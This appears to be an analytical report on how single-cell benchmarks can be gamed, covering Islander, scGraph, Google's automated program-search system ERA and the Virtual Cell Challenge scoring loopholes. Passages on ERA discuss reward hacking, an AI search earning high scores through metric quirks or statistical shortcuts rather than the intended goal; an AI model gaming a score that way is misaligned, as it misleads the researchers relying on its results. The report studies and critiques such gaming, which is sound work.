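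A stricter test would train Islander on some donors and score it on others. Wang and colleagues didn't report one, but it probably wouldn't solve the problem, because networks can often predict cell types accurately in new donors. In *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Guo and Henao (2026) trained a classifier that correctly labelled 99.2% of pancreas cells and 91.5% of blood cells from donors it had not seen. A network that accurate would place most new cells on the right islands, so it would keep much of its score while losing the relationships between types. Islander would probably be less accurate on the 144 fetal lung types, some of which are rare.

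Leakage therefore explains Islander's high scores, but not why an embedding that scores so well can be so bad. Holding out donors would reduce overfitting to the data but not to the metrics.

### A blind spot that the metrics share

In the fetal lung results, Islander scores at least as high as the atlas authors' own embedding on all 12 metrics. A weighted mean therefore ranks Islander higher whatever the weights. A harmonic mean, an average of ranks or a rule that counts only the worst metric would not put the authors' embedding ahead either, because a higher score on a metric never hurts a method under any of these rules. Islander's lead therefore does not depend on high scores on some metrics making up for lower scores on others, which a mean normally allows.

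Islander lost the arrangement of the cell types and the variation within them, and none of the metrics measures either. Ten of them treat the labels as a list of unrelated categories, and the other two measure only batch effects. This shared error is the common part in the variance formula for averaged errors, so adding more label-based metrics would not reduce it.

Open Problems uses islands to set part of its scoring scale. Two of its controls place cells by their labels, giving each cell type its own dimension so that all types are equally far apart. The platform calls the version with a little random noise a "perfect embedding". In the release candidate's results, the version without noise comes first on eight metrics, all of which use cell-type labels, so a score of 1 on those metrics means doing as well as a set of islands.

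The same control ranks only 19th of 25 on cell-cycle conservation, which doesn't use the labels. This suggests that Luecken and colleagues were right to include label-free measures of biology. Trajectory conservation, which checks whether developing cells keep their order, would have been especially relevant to Islander. Wang and colleagues did not test Islander on these metrics, so their result applies only to the 12 metrics they used, not to the full scIB suite. But each label-free measure has a weight of only 0.075 in scIB's score for an embedding, so failing one lowers that score by at most 0.075, which is less than Islander's lead in the fetal lung atlas.

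In an earlier version of the paper, *Metric Mirages in Cell Embeddings*, Wang and colleagues called the existing metrics "highly misleading". The published version calls them "incomplete", which fits the evidence better. Most of them correctly measured how well the embedding matched the labels, but none measured anything the labels left out.

### Later uses of scGraph

*SeuratIntegrate* (2025), a software package for comparing integration methods, includes scGraph and correctly classifies it as a label-based metric, since it uses the labels to find the centre of each cell type. Adding scGraph to a benchmark would check how the cell types are arranged, but errors in the labels would still affect the score. The Open Problems release candidate doesn't include scGraph.

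Developers have already begun to train models on something close to scGraph. Guo and Henao cite the Islander study as a reason to look beyond the scIB metrics, and they introduce a foundation model, scOntoFM. It uses the Cell Ontology, a hierarchy of cell types. The distance between two types is the number of steps from each up to their nearest shared ancestor. A variant of scGraph, scGraph-LCA, measures how well an embedding agrees with these distances.

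One part of scOntoFM's training directly rewards a high rank correlation between distances in the embedding and distances in the ontology. Across nine tissues, scOntoFM had almost the same average scIB score as the best competing model, SCimilarity (0.7958 against 0.7960), but scored much higher than the other models on scGraph-LCA in most tissues. When Guo and Henao removed that part of the training, the scIB score rose and the scGraph-LCA score dropped substantially.

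The high scGraph-LCA score is therefore weak evidence of a better embedding, for much the same reason that a high ARI was weak evidence for Islander. The ontology is also only a rough guide to gene activity. In Guo and Henao's data, the correlation between two cell types' distance in the ontology and the difference in their gene activity was 0.41.

They also report smaller gains on results that don't depend on the ontology. When the models predicted the activity of unmeasured genes in lung cancer tissue, the average correlation with the true values was 0.319 for scOntoFM and 0.314 for Geneformer. In breast cancer tissue, the figures were 0.388 and 0.369.

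Wang and colleagues argued that an equivalent of Islander for scGraph was possible but would be harder to design. scOntoFM also does well on other tasks, so it is not such a method, but it shows that training directly on scGraph-LCA, a close relative of scGraph, can raise scores on it. Its results also show that scIB and scGraph-LCA can conflict, so a benchmark that averaged them would reintroduce a trade-off that Islander had avoided.

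## Google's ERA: automated program search against the Open Problems score

Wang and colleagues designed a network by hand to score well on integration metrics. Google has automated much of this kind of work. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which writes and rewrites programs to raise a user-supplied score. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, announced the paper's publication in Nature on 19 May 2026.

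ERA's developers were trying to produce better methods, not to show what the metrics miss. One of their main tests was the Open Problems integration benchmark, where 40 of the methods ERA wrote scored higher than every published method.

### How the search works

ERA keeps a tree of programs. At each step it picks one and gives it to a language model, together with its score and output logs. The model writes a new version, which ERA runs and scores in an isolated environment, then adds to the tree. The integration experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each search produced 500 programs and took about seven hours.

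To decide which program to rewrite next, ERA calculates a priority for every program u in the tree:

priority(u) = R(u) + c × (1/N) × √V / (1 + v(u))

R(u) is the program's rank by score, rescaled so that the worst program has 0 and the best has 1. N is the number of programs. The visit count v(u) starts at 1 and rises by 1 whenever the program gains a descendant, and V is the sum of all visit counts. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and Aygün and colleagues used c = 1.

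Suppose the tree holds 100 programs with 400 visits in total (invented numbers). The second term is then 0.2 / (1 + v(u)). If the best program has 19 visits, its priority is 1.01. A new program with one visit gets a bonus of 0.10, so it has a higher priority than the leader if it ranks no more than eight places below it. This lets the search return to a neglected branch when rewrites of the leader stop helping.

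Because the formula uses ranks, a program that beats the old leader by 0.0001 gets the same rank as one that beats it by 0.1. The search therefore favours tiny gains as much as large ones, including gains that come from noise or a quirk of one metric.

The prompt for the integration task contained a description of the problem, the code for loading the data and computing the evaluation metrics, and usually a summary of a research idea. The model therefore had the exact definition of each metric. Human developers can read such code too, but few test 500 versions of a method in seven hours, as ERA did.

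### The integration experiment

To avoid overfitting to the benchmark, Aygün and colleagues ran the searches on a dataset that Open Problems doesn't use. They filtered a public repository for healthy human data with at least ten cell types and seven donors, found 22 candidates and chose one by hand. They drew two separate samples of 20,000 cells from it and used the score on the first to guide the search. When they ran several searches for the same method, they used the score on the second sample to choose which search's best program to keep.

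They then scored the chosen programs on the six Open Problems datasets, which contain 1,747,937 cells, using the platform's 13 metrics and its unweighted mean.

For nine methods in the benchmark, Aygün and colleagues included a summary of the original paper in ERA's prompt. One search had no advice, and another had a description of TabVI, a method without public code. The researchers then asked ERA to combine these 11 base methods in all 55 possible pairs. They took 21 further ideas from two Google tools: Deep Research, which searches the literature, and AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses.

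| Source of the idea | Methods | Above every published method |
|---|---|---|
| Base methods | 11 | 6 |
| Pairs of base methods | 55 | 29 |
| Deep Research | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 40 |

They ran three searches for each base method, so the 87 methods took at least 109 searches and about 54,500 programs.

ERA's version outscored the published version for eight of the nine existing methods. Better settings could explain part of this advantage, so Aygün and colleagues also automatically tuned the published methods' settings on the search data. ERA still improved on the tuned methods.

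Seven of the combinations and two of the AI co-scientist methods scored below a control that shuffles cells within each batch and does no integration.

Aygün and colleagues leave scANVI out of the comparison with published methods and treat it as a control because of label leakage. Excluding it is reasonable, but this removes a competitor that had narrowly beaten ComBat in earlier Open Problems results, and ComBat is the method ERA had to beat here.

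### The winning program

The best of the 87 methods scored 14% higher than ComBat. ERA wrote it when asked to implement BBKNN, short for batch balanced k-nearest neighbours. The program has four steps:

1. Adjust the counts so that every cell has the same total, take logarithms, and rescale each gene to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
2. Apply ComBat, which estimates how each batch shifts and stretches the values of each gene, and reverses those changes.
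3. Run principal component analysis on the corrected values and keep up to 100 components as the embedding.
4. Look for each cell's nearest neighbours in every batch separately, merge the lists, and link each cell to the closest candidates in a graph.

The fourth step is the idea behind BBKNN. If batch effects remain, an ordinary search finds a cell's neighbours mostly in its own batch. Searching each batch separately creates links between batches. The published BBKNN does this on uncorrected components, while ERA's program first removes the simpler batch effects with ComBat.

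ERA's program also changes the balancing between batches. By default, it finds ten neighbours per batch for each cell but keeps only the 50 closest overall. With six or more batches, it therefore drops the most distant candidates, whichever batch they come from. This weakens the balance, but it may protect a cell type that some batches lack, because its cells can lose their links to dissimilar cells in those batches.

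ERA added ComBat to the program at attempt 429 of 500. Aygün and colleagues then removed and swapped parts of the program to see which mattered. ComBat correction was critical for both ERA's implementation of BBKNN and the published package, so an analyst could get some of the benefit by running two existing tools, ComBat and BBKNN, in sequence.

### Scores that the published BBKNN could not earn

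Aygün and colleagues report that the winning program equalled or beat the published BBKNN on every dataset and on 11 of the 13 metrics. Much of that result comes from the published BBKNN scoring zero on 43 of its 78 results, mostly because it returns only a graph. ERA's program returns a graph, an embedding and a corrected gene table.

| Output needed | Metrics | Published BBKNN | ERA's program |
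|---|---|---|---|
| Gene table | HVG conservation | No result, counted as 0 | Values corrected by ComBat |
| Embedding | Batch silhouette, cell-type silhouette, isolated label silhouette, principal component regression, cell-cycle conservation, kBET | No result, counted as 0 | Components of the corrected values |
| Graph | NMI, ARI, isolated label F1, cLISI, iLISI, graph connectivity | Neighbours in uncorrected components | Neighbours in corrected components |

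No program can do worse than the published BBKNN on the seven metrics in the first two rows, so ERA's program must have lost on two of the six graph metrics and equalled or beaten the published version on the other four. That is still better than the original's record, but by a much narrower margin than 11 out of 13.

The missing results also affect the overall score. If the new embedding and gene table averaged only 0.5 on those 43 results, they would add 0.28 to BBKNN's overall score even if the graph were identical.

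This doesn't explain the 14% lead over ComBat. ComBat returns a corrected gene table, from which one can compute both an embedding and a graph, so it has far fewer gaps to fill.

But the leading aggregate score comes from two outputs combined. According to comments in the program, metrics such as silhouette and principal component regression will evaluate the embedding, and the scIB metrics will use the custom graph. The embedding is corrected only with ComBat, while the graph is corrected with both ComBat and BBKNN. An analyst who clusters cells with the graph therefore benefits from both corrections, but one who measures distances in the embedding benefits only from ComBat.

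Missing results also lowered the scores of some of ERA's programs. The weakest of the three BBKNN searches ended with a program that produced only 30 of the 78 results, which limits its overall score to 0.38. The weakest Scanorama and TabVI programs produced 57 and 45 results, respectively. The searches ran on only 20,000 cells, so a program that needed too much memory or time for a large dataset was not penalised until the final test.

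### How the margins compare with the variation between runs

Aygün and colleagues told a referee that scores vary between runs by about 5%. The winner's 14% lead is nearly three times that. Nature published this exchange in the paper's *Peer Review File*, where another reviewer, Referee 9, calls the gains modest for the top method and minimal for most of the others that beat ComBat.

A lead of 2% or 3% is smaller than the usual difference between two runs of the same search. If a search typically produced programs exactly as good as ComBat, about half of its runs would score above ComBat. Another round of searches would probably produce a different list of winners, and the count of 40 could change considerably even if the average quality stayed the same.

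The 5% is mostly a difference between programs, because every run writes a new one, so it doesn't imply that the winning program's score would change by 5% if it were rerun on the same datasets. But Aygün and colleagues identified the best of 87 methods by its score on those datasets, so some of its lead may be specific to those datasets. In the extreme case where all 87 methods were as good as ComBat and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 5%, the highest would be about 12% ahead by luck. The real effect of luck must be smaller, since the programs differ in quality and the tests with parts removed point to a cause for the winner's success.

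Aygün and colleagues also compared tree search with the simpler strategy of having a language model write 1,000 independent programs and keeping the best one. In this comparison, ERA wrote only 128 programs per search. The table shows the best score from three experiments on the second sample of the search data.

| Language model | Best of 1,000 | ERA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | +0.0246 |
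| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | +0.0203 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | +0.0073 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | −0.0069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | +0.0180 |

Scores in this comparison typically vary by about 0.01 between experiments, and by more for GPT-5. Tree search therefore has a clear advantage for three of the models, while the differences for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 could be due to chance. GPT-5 got the highest score in the table without tree search. Aygün and colleagues expect difficult tasks to saturate as models improve, which would make it easier to push this aggregate score towards its limit.

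### The referees' objections

Besides objecting to the size of the gains, Referee 9 criticised the best method for combining two existing ones and would have preferred a completely different approach that clearly outperformed them. The referee also suspected that the developers chose integration because its benchmark is easy to score, and pointed out that integration only prepares data for analysis and does not itself produce biological insights.

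The first objection is more about originality than usefulness. A combination of old methods can help analysts as much as a new method if it really integrates data better.

Referee 9 also points out that the cell-type labels come from clusters that earlier models produced, so they are not a clear ground truth. The referee adds that when the batches are different patients, integration probably removes real biological differences between them. The batches in ERA's search data were donors, and the data came from a study of how to harmonise cell-type labels automatically. A program could raise its score on such data by reproducing the clusters behind the labels and by removing differences between people.

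The referee noted that these problems affect the benchmark in general and concluded that ERA "does accomplish the stated goal of improving the metric as directed". The file contains no reply to this report.

Referee 5 raised the risk of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended job. Aygün and colleagues agreed that the risk is real and replied that people must examine the code. They said they had done so for the examples in the paper and had kept the test results away from the system that optimised the programs.

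These precautions work against some forms of cheating. Someone who reads a program can see whether it copies cell-type labels into the output or contains hard-coded answers. The winning program does neither. It uses the batch labels but not the cell-type labels, so it cannot build islands directly from the cell-type labels the way Islander does.

Reading the code is less useful for telling whether a legitimate-looking method suits the metrics better than it suits the biology. Islander is an ordinary classifier, and nothing in its code would look like an attempt to cheat. The published inspection of the 33 base programs checked only whether each program followed the method in its prompt. Two did not, including one that was supposed to implement LIGER but used ComBat.

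ComBat, or something close to it, appeared in other searches whose instructions did not include it. Two of the three searches without advice ended with ComBat, and the third rescaled every gene separately in each batch, which is a similar correction. Including the winning BBKNN program, there are five such cases.

The explanation may be that ComBat is a good method, or that principal component regression scores it unusually highly. This metric detects only differences between the batches' means, which ComBat removes, and ComBat got a perfect score on it in the earlier Open Problems results. Running the same searches without principal component regression would help to distinguish the two explanations. Even if the metric does favour ComBat, that wouldn't explain the winner's 14% lead over ComBat, because both methods would benefit equally.

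Another referee asked for a discussion of failures. Aygün and colleagues replied that they had added a section on limitations, including reward hacking when a score doesn't match the goal. The Discussion in the revised preprint has no such section, although it covers the safety risks of making expert work easier.

In the supplement to the Nature paper, Aygün and colleagues explain that users must revise the scoring function when a search fails to reach their real goal. They also give an example from a simulated zebrafish larva, in which the system had to find the rules that govern neural activity. Without constraints, the search produced models that predicted activity through statistical shortcuts. It recovered the true mechanisms only after the researchers supplied wiring diagrams of the neurons. The researchers could recognise the shortcuts because they knew how the simulation worked, but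 nobody has equivalent knowledge about integrated cells.

### Held-out data and held-out metrics

The test on six new datasets is a strong check for overfitting to the data. The programs had to work on about 87 times as many cells as the search used, including mouse cells, while the search data were human. A program that only fitted peculiarities of the search data would probably have lost its advantage.

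The test says much less about overfitting to the metrics, because the search and the test used the same ones.

Aygün and colleagues report no scores for the integration methods on metrics outside the Open Problems suite. Their plots of the winning program's result for immune cells show clear clusters of cell types and well-mixed batches, but the suite already measures both qualities, and Islander would produce similar plots.

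The best programs are public, so another group could score them on other metrics. Trajectory conservation, the one scIB metric that Open Problems left out, would be a good candidate. scGraph would be another, although its biases may favour a program based on BBKNN.

A stricter experiment would remove one metric from the score and its code from the prompt, run the search, and then check whether that metric had improved as well. Removing ARI but keeping NMI would be a weak test because both compare clusters with the same cell-type labels. Removing cell-cycle conservation would be more informative because it doesn't use those labels.

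ERA's other tasks show when held-out data are enough. In one, it wrote programs to forecast US COVID-19 hospital admissions. The score compared each forecast with the admissions hospitals later reported, so it depended on real events, not labels from an earlier model. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the combined forecast coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (lower is better).

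Even in forecasting, a short test could mislead. One referee worried that a model might do well in a quiet period by predicting a low, steady number, so the developers added plots of the forecasts. In one three-week test, the season-long approach scored 14.39, worse than the combined forecast's 12.85, while ERA's best combination of two methods scored 11.63. Longer tests can settle such doubts about forecasting, but more data of the same kind would not settle them for integration, because the same metrics would be used again.

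Organisers can also build safeguards into the score. CaliMem, from October 2026, sets a submission's score to zero if it fails validity checks. A submission therefore cannot make up for a failed check by doing well elsewhere, as it could if the check were one more metric in a mean. The rule would also steer an automated search away from such failures, because a program with a score of zero falls to the bottom of the ranking. But it would work only for failures that someone had thought to check. For example, a rule against using cell-type labels would exclude Islander, but not a program that lost the same relationships between cell types without using the labels.

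## The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025: transformations that raised the score

The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge was a contest for programs that predict how cells react when someone silences a gene. On three metrics, an entry could not score below zero, however large its errors. This limited the penalty for large errors, whereas in CaliMem a score of zero penalised entries. Participants discovered that they could climb the leaderboard by making their predictions less accurate.

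### The task and the three metrics

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, wanted to know whether a model can replace a laboratory experiment called Perturb-seq, in which biologists use CRISPRi to turn down one gene in each cell, then sequence the cell's RNA to see how the activity of other genes has changed. Arc did this for 300 genes in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells. According to *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, a company that took part, entrants received the results for 150 of these genes, while Arc kept 50 for the live leaderboard and 100 for the final test.

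Arc Institute (2025) announced a first prize of $100,000 and said that only the final test set would determine the ranking. It also hoped the contest would "stress-test our evaluation framework".

The differential expression score (DES) measures whether a model identifies the right genes as changed. A statistical test compares the perturbed cells with control cells, in which no gene was silenced, and lists the genes whose activity differs. DES is the fraction of the truly changed genes that also appear on the predicted list. If the predicted list is longer than the true list, it is shortened to the same length by keeping the genes with the largest predicted changes (*PRiMeFlow*, 2026).

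The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measures whether a model can tell the effects of silencing different genes apart. It compares the predicted effect of silencing a gene with the true effect of silencing each gene in the test, using the sum of the absolute differences over all measured genes as the distance. The score is 1 if the closest true effect belongs to the right gene, and random guesses average about 0.5.

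The third metric, mean absolute error (MAE), is the average difference between predicted and true activity over about 18,000 genes. Both PDS and MAE use the average of all cells with the same silenced gene, so neither measures differences between individual cells.

Lapierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, a participant's account, explains how Arc combined the metrics. The baseline was a prediction that silencing any gene has the average effect seen in the training data. On each metric, an entry scored 0 if it matched the baseline or did worse, 1 if it was perfect, and something in between if it improved on the baseline. The aggregate score was the mean of the three results. If m is an entry's raw result, b is the baseline's and the scaling is linear, the formulas are:

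scaled DES or PDS = max(0, (m − b) / (1 − b))

scaled MAE = max(0, (b − m) / b)

### When further error costs nothing

The average effect is hard to beat on MAE because silencing one gene hardly changes most others, and much of the remaining variation is noise. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models did worse than this baseline. Their scaled MAE was already 0, so larger errors could not lower it further. Clipping in Open Problems similarly stops further losses from lowering a method's score.

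In the following invented example, a team first submits ordinary predictions and then multiplies all the predicted effects by a large number.

| Entry | DES | PDS | MAE | Aggregate with the floor | Aggregate without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary predictions | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.033 | 0.104 | 0.070 |
| Exaggerated predictions | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.300 | 0.256 | −2.744 |

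Exaggerating the predictions more than doubles the aggregate score when the scaled MAE has a floor, even though the error becomes nine times as large. If the floor were removed, the scaled MAE would fall from −0.1 to −9, and the team's first entry would score far higher than the exaggerated one.

Even without the floor, the score would allow some exaggeration, because the mean lets gains on DES and PDS offset a loss on MAE. In this example, the same gains would offset the loss until MAE reached about 0.047, more than one and a half times the baseline's.

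The errors in the real contest were much larger. Lapierre reports that the winner's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline's and was the lowest in the top ten. Without the floor, the winner's aggregate would have been below −11 even with perfect scores on the other two metrics.

Lapierre also found that all the top 50 entries would have had negative scores without the floor. This shows how far their predictions were from realistic values, but not who would have won under a different rule, because teams chose those predictions knowing that the error would not count against them, and many could have submitted more cautious ones.

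### Why larger predictions improve discrimination

Multiplying every predicted effect by the same number can raise PDS, even though it adds no information about biology. Suppose an experiment measures only two genes, X and Y. Silencing gene A raises X by 4 and leaves Y unchanged, while silencing gene B lowers Y by 1 and leaves X unchanged. A team predicts that silencing A will raise X by 1 and Y by 3. The total size of the predicted effect is correct, but the team has assigned most of it to the wrong gene.

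| Multiplier | Predicted change in X and Y | Distance to true effect of A | Distance to true effect of B | Average error per gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 and 30 | 36 | 41 | 18 |

The original prediction is closer to B because B's true effect is small, and a small effect is fairly close to any small prediction. As the prediction grows, this advantage disappears, and the prediction's slight agreement with A on gene X makes it closer to A. The exaggerated prediction therefore counts as a success under PDS, although its average error is six times as large.

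Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, found the same behaviour in real data. They used measurements from K562, a leukaemia cell line, unchanged as predictions for the contest's stem cells. PDS was only slightly above 0.5 for the 115 silenced genes that the two datasets shared, but close to 0.8 when they replaced the sum of differences with cosine distance, which considers only direction.

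Rescaling each predicted effect to the same total size as the true one hardly raised the perturbation discrimination score (PDS). Multiplying all the predicted effects by increasingly large constants raised it sharply before it levelled off. Liu, Zhang and colleagues proved that for very large constants, the ranking depends only on whether the predicted and true changes have the same sign, with more weight on genes whose true changes are larger.

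They write that this is a property of distances that combine size and direction, not "hacking". They had an interest in the question, because their team came third with a model that multiplied its predictions by a factor chosen on the training data to raise PDS.

Their argument is partly convincing. The K562 measurements contained useful information about direction, which the original PDS mostly missed, and someone who knows the multiplier can divide it out. Scaling also could not have given a high PDS to predictions with random directions. But Arc wanted predictions that could substitute for an experiment, and the exaggerated values cannot. Two teams with equally good models could also get very different scores if only one knew about the multiplier.

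### Control cells and the differential expression score

Other transformations raised DES. Shortly before the November deadline, gmdbioinformatics reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that participants on the contest's Discord forum had multiplied their scores by increasing the variance of their predictions or taking logarithms. In some cases, transformed random data scored higher than the top models.

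In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, Chu explains how the logarithm affected DES. Entrants submitted their own control cells with their predictions, and some left the controls as raw counts but replaced each count x in the perturbed cells with log(1 + x). This mismatch makes practically every gene look changed, so DES keeps only the K genes with the largest apparent changes. A count of 100 becomes about 4.6, a 22-fold drop, while a count of 1 becomes 0.69, a 1.4-fold drop, so the K genes are the most active ones.

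These were good guesses. Chu's team had noticed in the training data that the genes that changed were often highly active in control cells, and some changed in about 100 of the 150 experiments. A standard test detects changes in active genes more easily, and Chu points out that the contest set no minimum size for a change.

Chu and two classmates gave up on building a serious model and looked for ways to exploit such patterns. They published the following scores out of 100.

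| Method | DES | PDS | MAE | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the cells of the training experiment with the most similar cell and RNA counts | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.036 | 5.8 |
| Estimate how many genes change, then choose the most active ones | 0.239 | 0.519 | 0.157 | 5.3 |
| Set control cells close to zero and submit the same average cell for every silenced gene | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 10.19 |

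The first method used two figures from the files Arc gave entrants, the number of cells it had measured for each silenced gene and the amount of RNA it had typically counted per cell. Both are related to how strongly the cells reacted. The method scored 9.4 until Arc corrected a mistake in its PDS calculation in early October.

Arc updated its software to reject entries that mixed raw counts with logarithms. Chu then realised that control cells with almost no activity would have the same effect as the logarithm and pass the new check (the third method in the table). Final submissions had already begun, so Chu tested this method only on the training data and never got an official score.

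The third method makes the same prediction for every silenced gene, so it contains no information about any particular gene's effect. It also leaves MAE at about the baseline level, because it changes only the control cells. Removing the floor on MAE would therefore not have stopped it. To prevent it, Arc would have had to supply the control cells itself.

Harlan Stevens, one of Chu's classmates, reports that in an earlier attempt the team scored 4.78 by matching each test gene to the training gene with the most similar name and copying its effect. Matching genes by their known functions scored 4.46, and matching them with a neural network's representation of genes scored 3.40. These scores predate the correction to PDS, and about half of the genes had no match with a similar name, so the team submitted unchanged control cells for those. Still, if matching genes by name can score about as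 well as matching them by function, the leaderboard is a poor guide for developers at that end of the ranking.

The three scaled metrics had equal weights, but the same raw gain raised some scaled scores more than others. With linear scaling, the first two rows of Chu's table imply baselines of about 0.10 for DES and 0.52 for PDS, so a raw gain of 0.01 adds about 0.011 to the scaled DES but 0.021 to the scaled PDS. According to Arc Institute, the second-placed team, XLearning Lab, designed its entry around a similar observation, that PDS had roughly twice the weight of DES.

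DES also had less room to rise. Lapierre split the real cells for each silenced gene into two halves and scored one half against the other. Even then, DES was only about 39%, probably because the test picked up random fluctuations in genes with almost no activity. With MAE no longer a factor and DES limited, PDS "became almost the sole decider of the whole competition", another participant, lcmchris, concluded in the post *virtual cell challenge*.

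### The final ranking and the Generalist Prize

More than 5,000 people from 114 countries registered for the contest, over 1,200 teams submitted results and over 300 made a final submission. BioMap Research came first with a model that combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. BioMap trained the model to directly optimise a mixture of PDS, DES and a small amount of MAE.

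The final test used silenced genes that no team had seen. This protected against overfitting to the data but not against these transformations, which work equally well on any set of genes.

Arc noticed during the contest that MAE no longer influenced the leaderboard. It thought a drastic rule change would be unfair to teams that had already worked under the existing rules, so it added a separate $100,000 award, the Generalist Prize. Arc took the 50 final entries with the highest scores on the original metrics, ranked them on seven metrics, four of them new, and gave the prize to the entry with the best average rank. The new metrics were three correlations between predicted and true results and a measure of how well a model separates changed genes from unchanged ones. Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, won with a generative model trained on about 7 million cells.

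This ranking covers more aspects of a prediction, and MAE counts again because a larger error can lower an entry by several places. But scaling up all the predicted effects by the same factor doesn't change the correlations, so MAE was still the main defence against exaggeration, and it had one seventh of the weight. A team also had to do well on the original metrics to be among the 50, which may have excluded accurate but cautious models.

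Arc found that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all metrics, although they had improved considerably at telling perturbations apart and identifying changed genes. BioMap said that purely AI-based methods did not consistently beat statistical baselines on DES and MAE. Lapierre came 38th with kernel ridge regression, a fairly simple statistical method, after finding that it outperformed several more complicated neural networks.

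Some teams openly treated the contest as a game, and Lapierre mentions entries called "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion". But the prizewinners relied on more than transformations. Arc says teams still needed real biological signals to do well on DES, and Chu later said the winning methods used biology but did not try to predict the size of the effects.

### Turbine's defence of the metrics

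Turbine, which builds models of cells, entered a regression model that finished 15th. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) reports that the entry also came third in the generalist ranking. Turbine argues that the metrics "are not nearly as flawed as portrayed". They measure different aspects of a prediction, and nobody can choose a perfect metric without knowing what the prediction is for. Some users need to know which genes change, and others by how much. Turbine therefore calls Arc's choices "a reasonable first attempt", though it also wants Arc to make the metrics harder to exploit.

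The company has an interest in this conclusion, since its own placing means more if the contest's metrics are credible. Its argument is still reasonable for the three metrics individually, because each measures something a biologist might want to know. Much of the damage came from the rules around the metrics, especially the floor and the freedom of entrants to submit their own control cells. These rules would have caused trouble whatever the predictions were for.

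Other successful participants were less satisfied with the metrics. pablormier, in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, calls them well intentioned but says their limitations made it hard to assess models reliably. Turbine itself warns that if a metric has loopholes, "the models will find and exploit them".

### What changed in 2026

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) says that a narrow scoring function "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". For the second contest, Arc introduced a harder task and a new score with six metrics. Teams had to predict the effects of silencing 300 genes in cell types for which they had no such measurements. Arc supplied no training set, only unperturbed cells from six cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final test. Teams could train on any other data they could find.

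*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the new scoring in detail. Several changes to the scoring address problems from 2025.

| 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| PDS adds up differences, so larger predictions can score higher. | PDS uses cosine distance, so the overall size of a prediction has no effect. |
| Entrants supply the control cells used to find changed genes. | The grader compares predictions with real control cells. |
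| Entrants choose how many cells to submit. | Entrants submit 400 cells for each silenced gene. |
| A perfect prediction scores 1, which noise makes unattainable. | A second sample of real cells scores 1. |
| The only error metric has a floor at 0. | One of two error metrics has a floor at 0. |

The two error metrics are mse, the squared error over all genes, and nmae, the error on genes that truly change. The other three metrics, fid, reach and jac, measure in different ways whether a model finds the genes that change and the direction of each change. Each of the six metrics has a weight of one sixth.

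The mse score still has a floor, but exaggerating predictions no longer raises the aggregate score. If a team predicts every change correctly and then multiplies its predictions by 10, its nmae becomes 9, compared with about 1.0 for the baseline and 0.4 for a second sample of real cells. Its scaled nmae score is then about −13, which alone lowers the aggregate score by more than 2, and PDS doesn't rise to compensate.

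The mse metric favours cautious predictions instead. Apart from a correction for noise, it is approximately

mse ≈ 1 − 2ρc + ρ²

where ρ is the size of the predicted effect divided by the size of the true one, and c is the cosine similarity between them. For a prediction with c = 0.3 and the correct size, mse is 1.4, which is worse than the baseline's 0.989 and scores 0. If the team shrinks the prediction to 30% of the true size, mse falls to 0.91 and the scaled score rises to about 0.08. Shrinking an uncertain estimate is normal statistical practice, so this incentive does less harm than the one in 2025, but the best-scoring size is still smaller than the true one.

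The floor can also hide progress. Wang, Yuan and colleagues developed an entry called VenusCell with a team of AI agents steered by people. At first, its predictions always scored 0 on mse, so the agents could not tell whether a change had made the error larger or smaller. A researcher noticed the zeros, and the system began to track the unclipped error as a separate goal. Three days later it made its largest gain of the month, from about 0.134 to 0.179.

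Illumina (2026), which makes sequencing machines, announced on 19 November that its laboratory had won. The table gives the final test scores of the top three teams and VenusCell, which came 102nd of 807.

| Team | PDS | mse | nmae | fid | reach | jac | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.831 | 0.684 | 0.440 | 0.191 | 0.429 | 0.064 | 0.4399 |
| FlowState | 0.836 | 0.363 | 0.329 | 0.169 | 0.313 | −0.002 | 0.3348 |
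| X-team | 0.735 | 0.468 | 0.304 | 0.066 | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.3263 |
| VenusCell | 0.722 | 0.225 | 0.134 | 0.049 | 0.191 | −0.002 | 0.2199 |

Illumina beat the baseline on all six metrics, including both measures of error, whereas the 2025 winner's error was more than 37 times the baseline's. About half of Illumina's lead over FlowState comes from mse. This is good evidence that the new score gives teams a reason to predict realistic sizes. Illumina's data probably also contributed much to its lead, since it had its own atlas of silenced genes in more than 200 cell lines.

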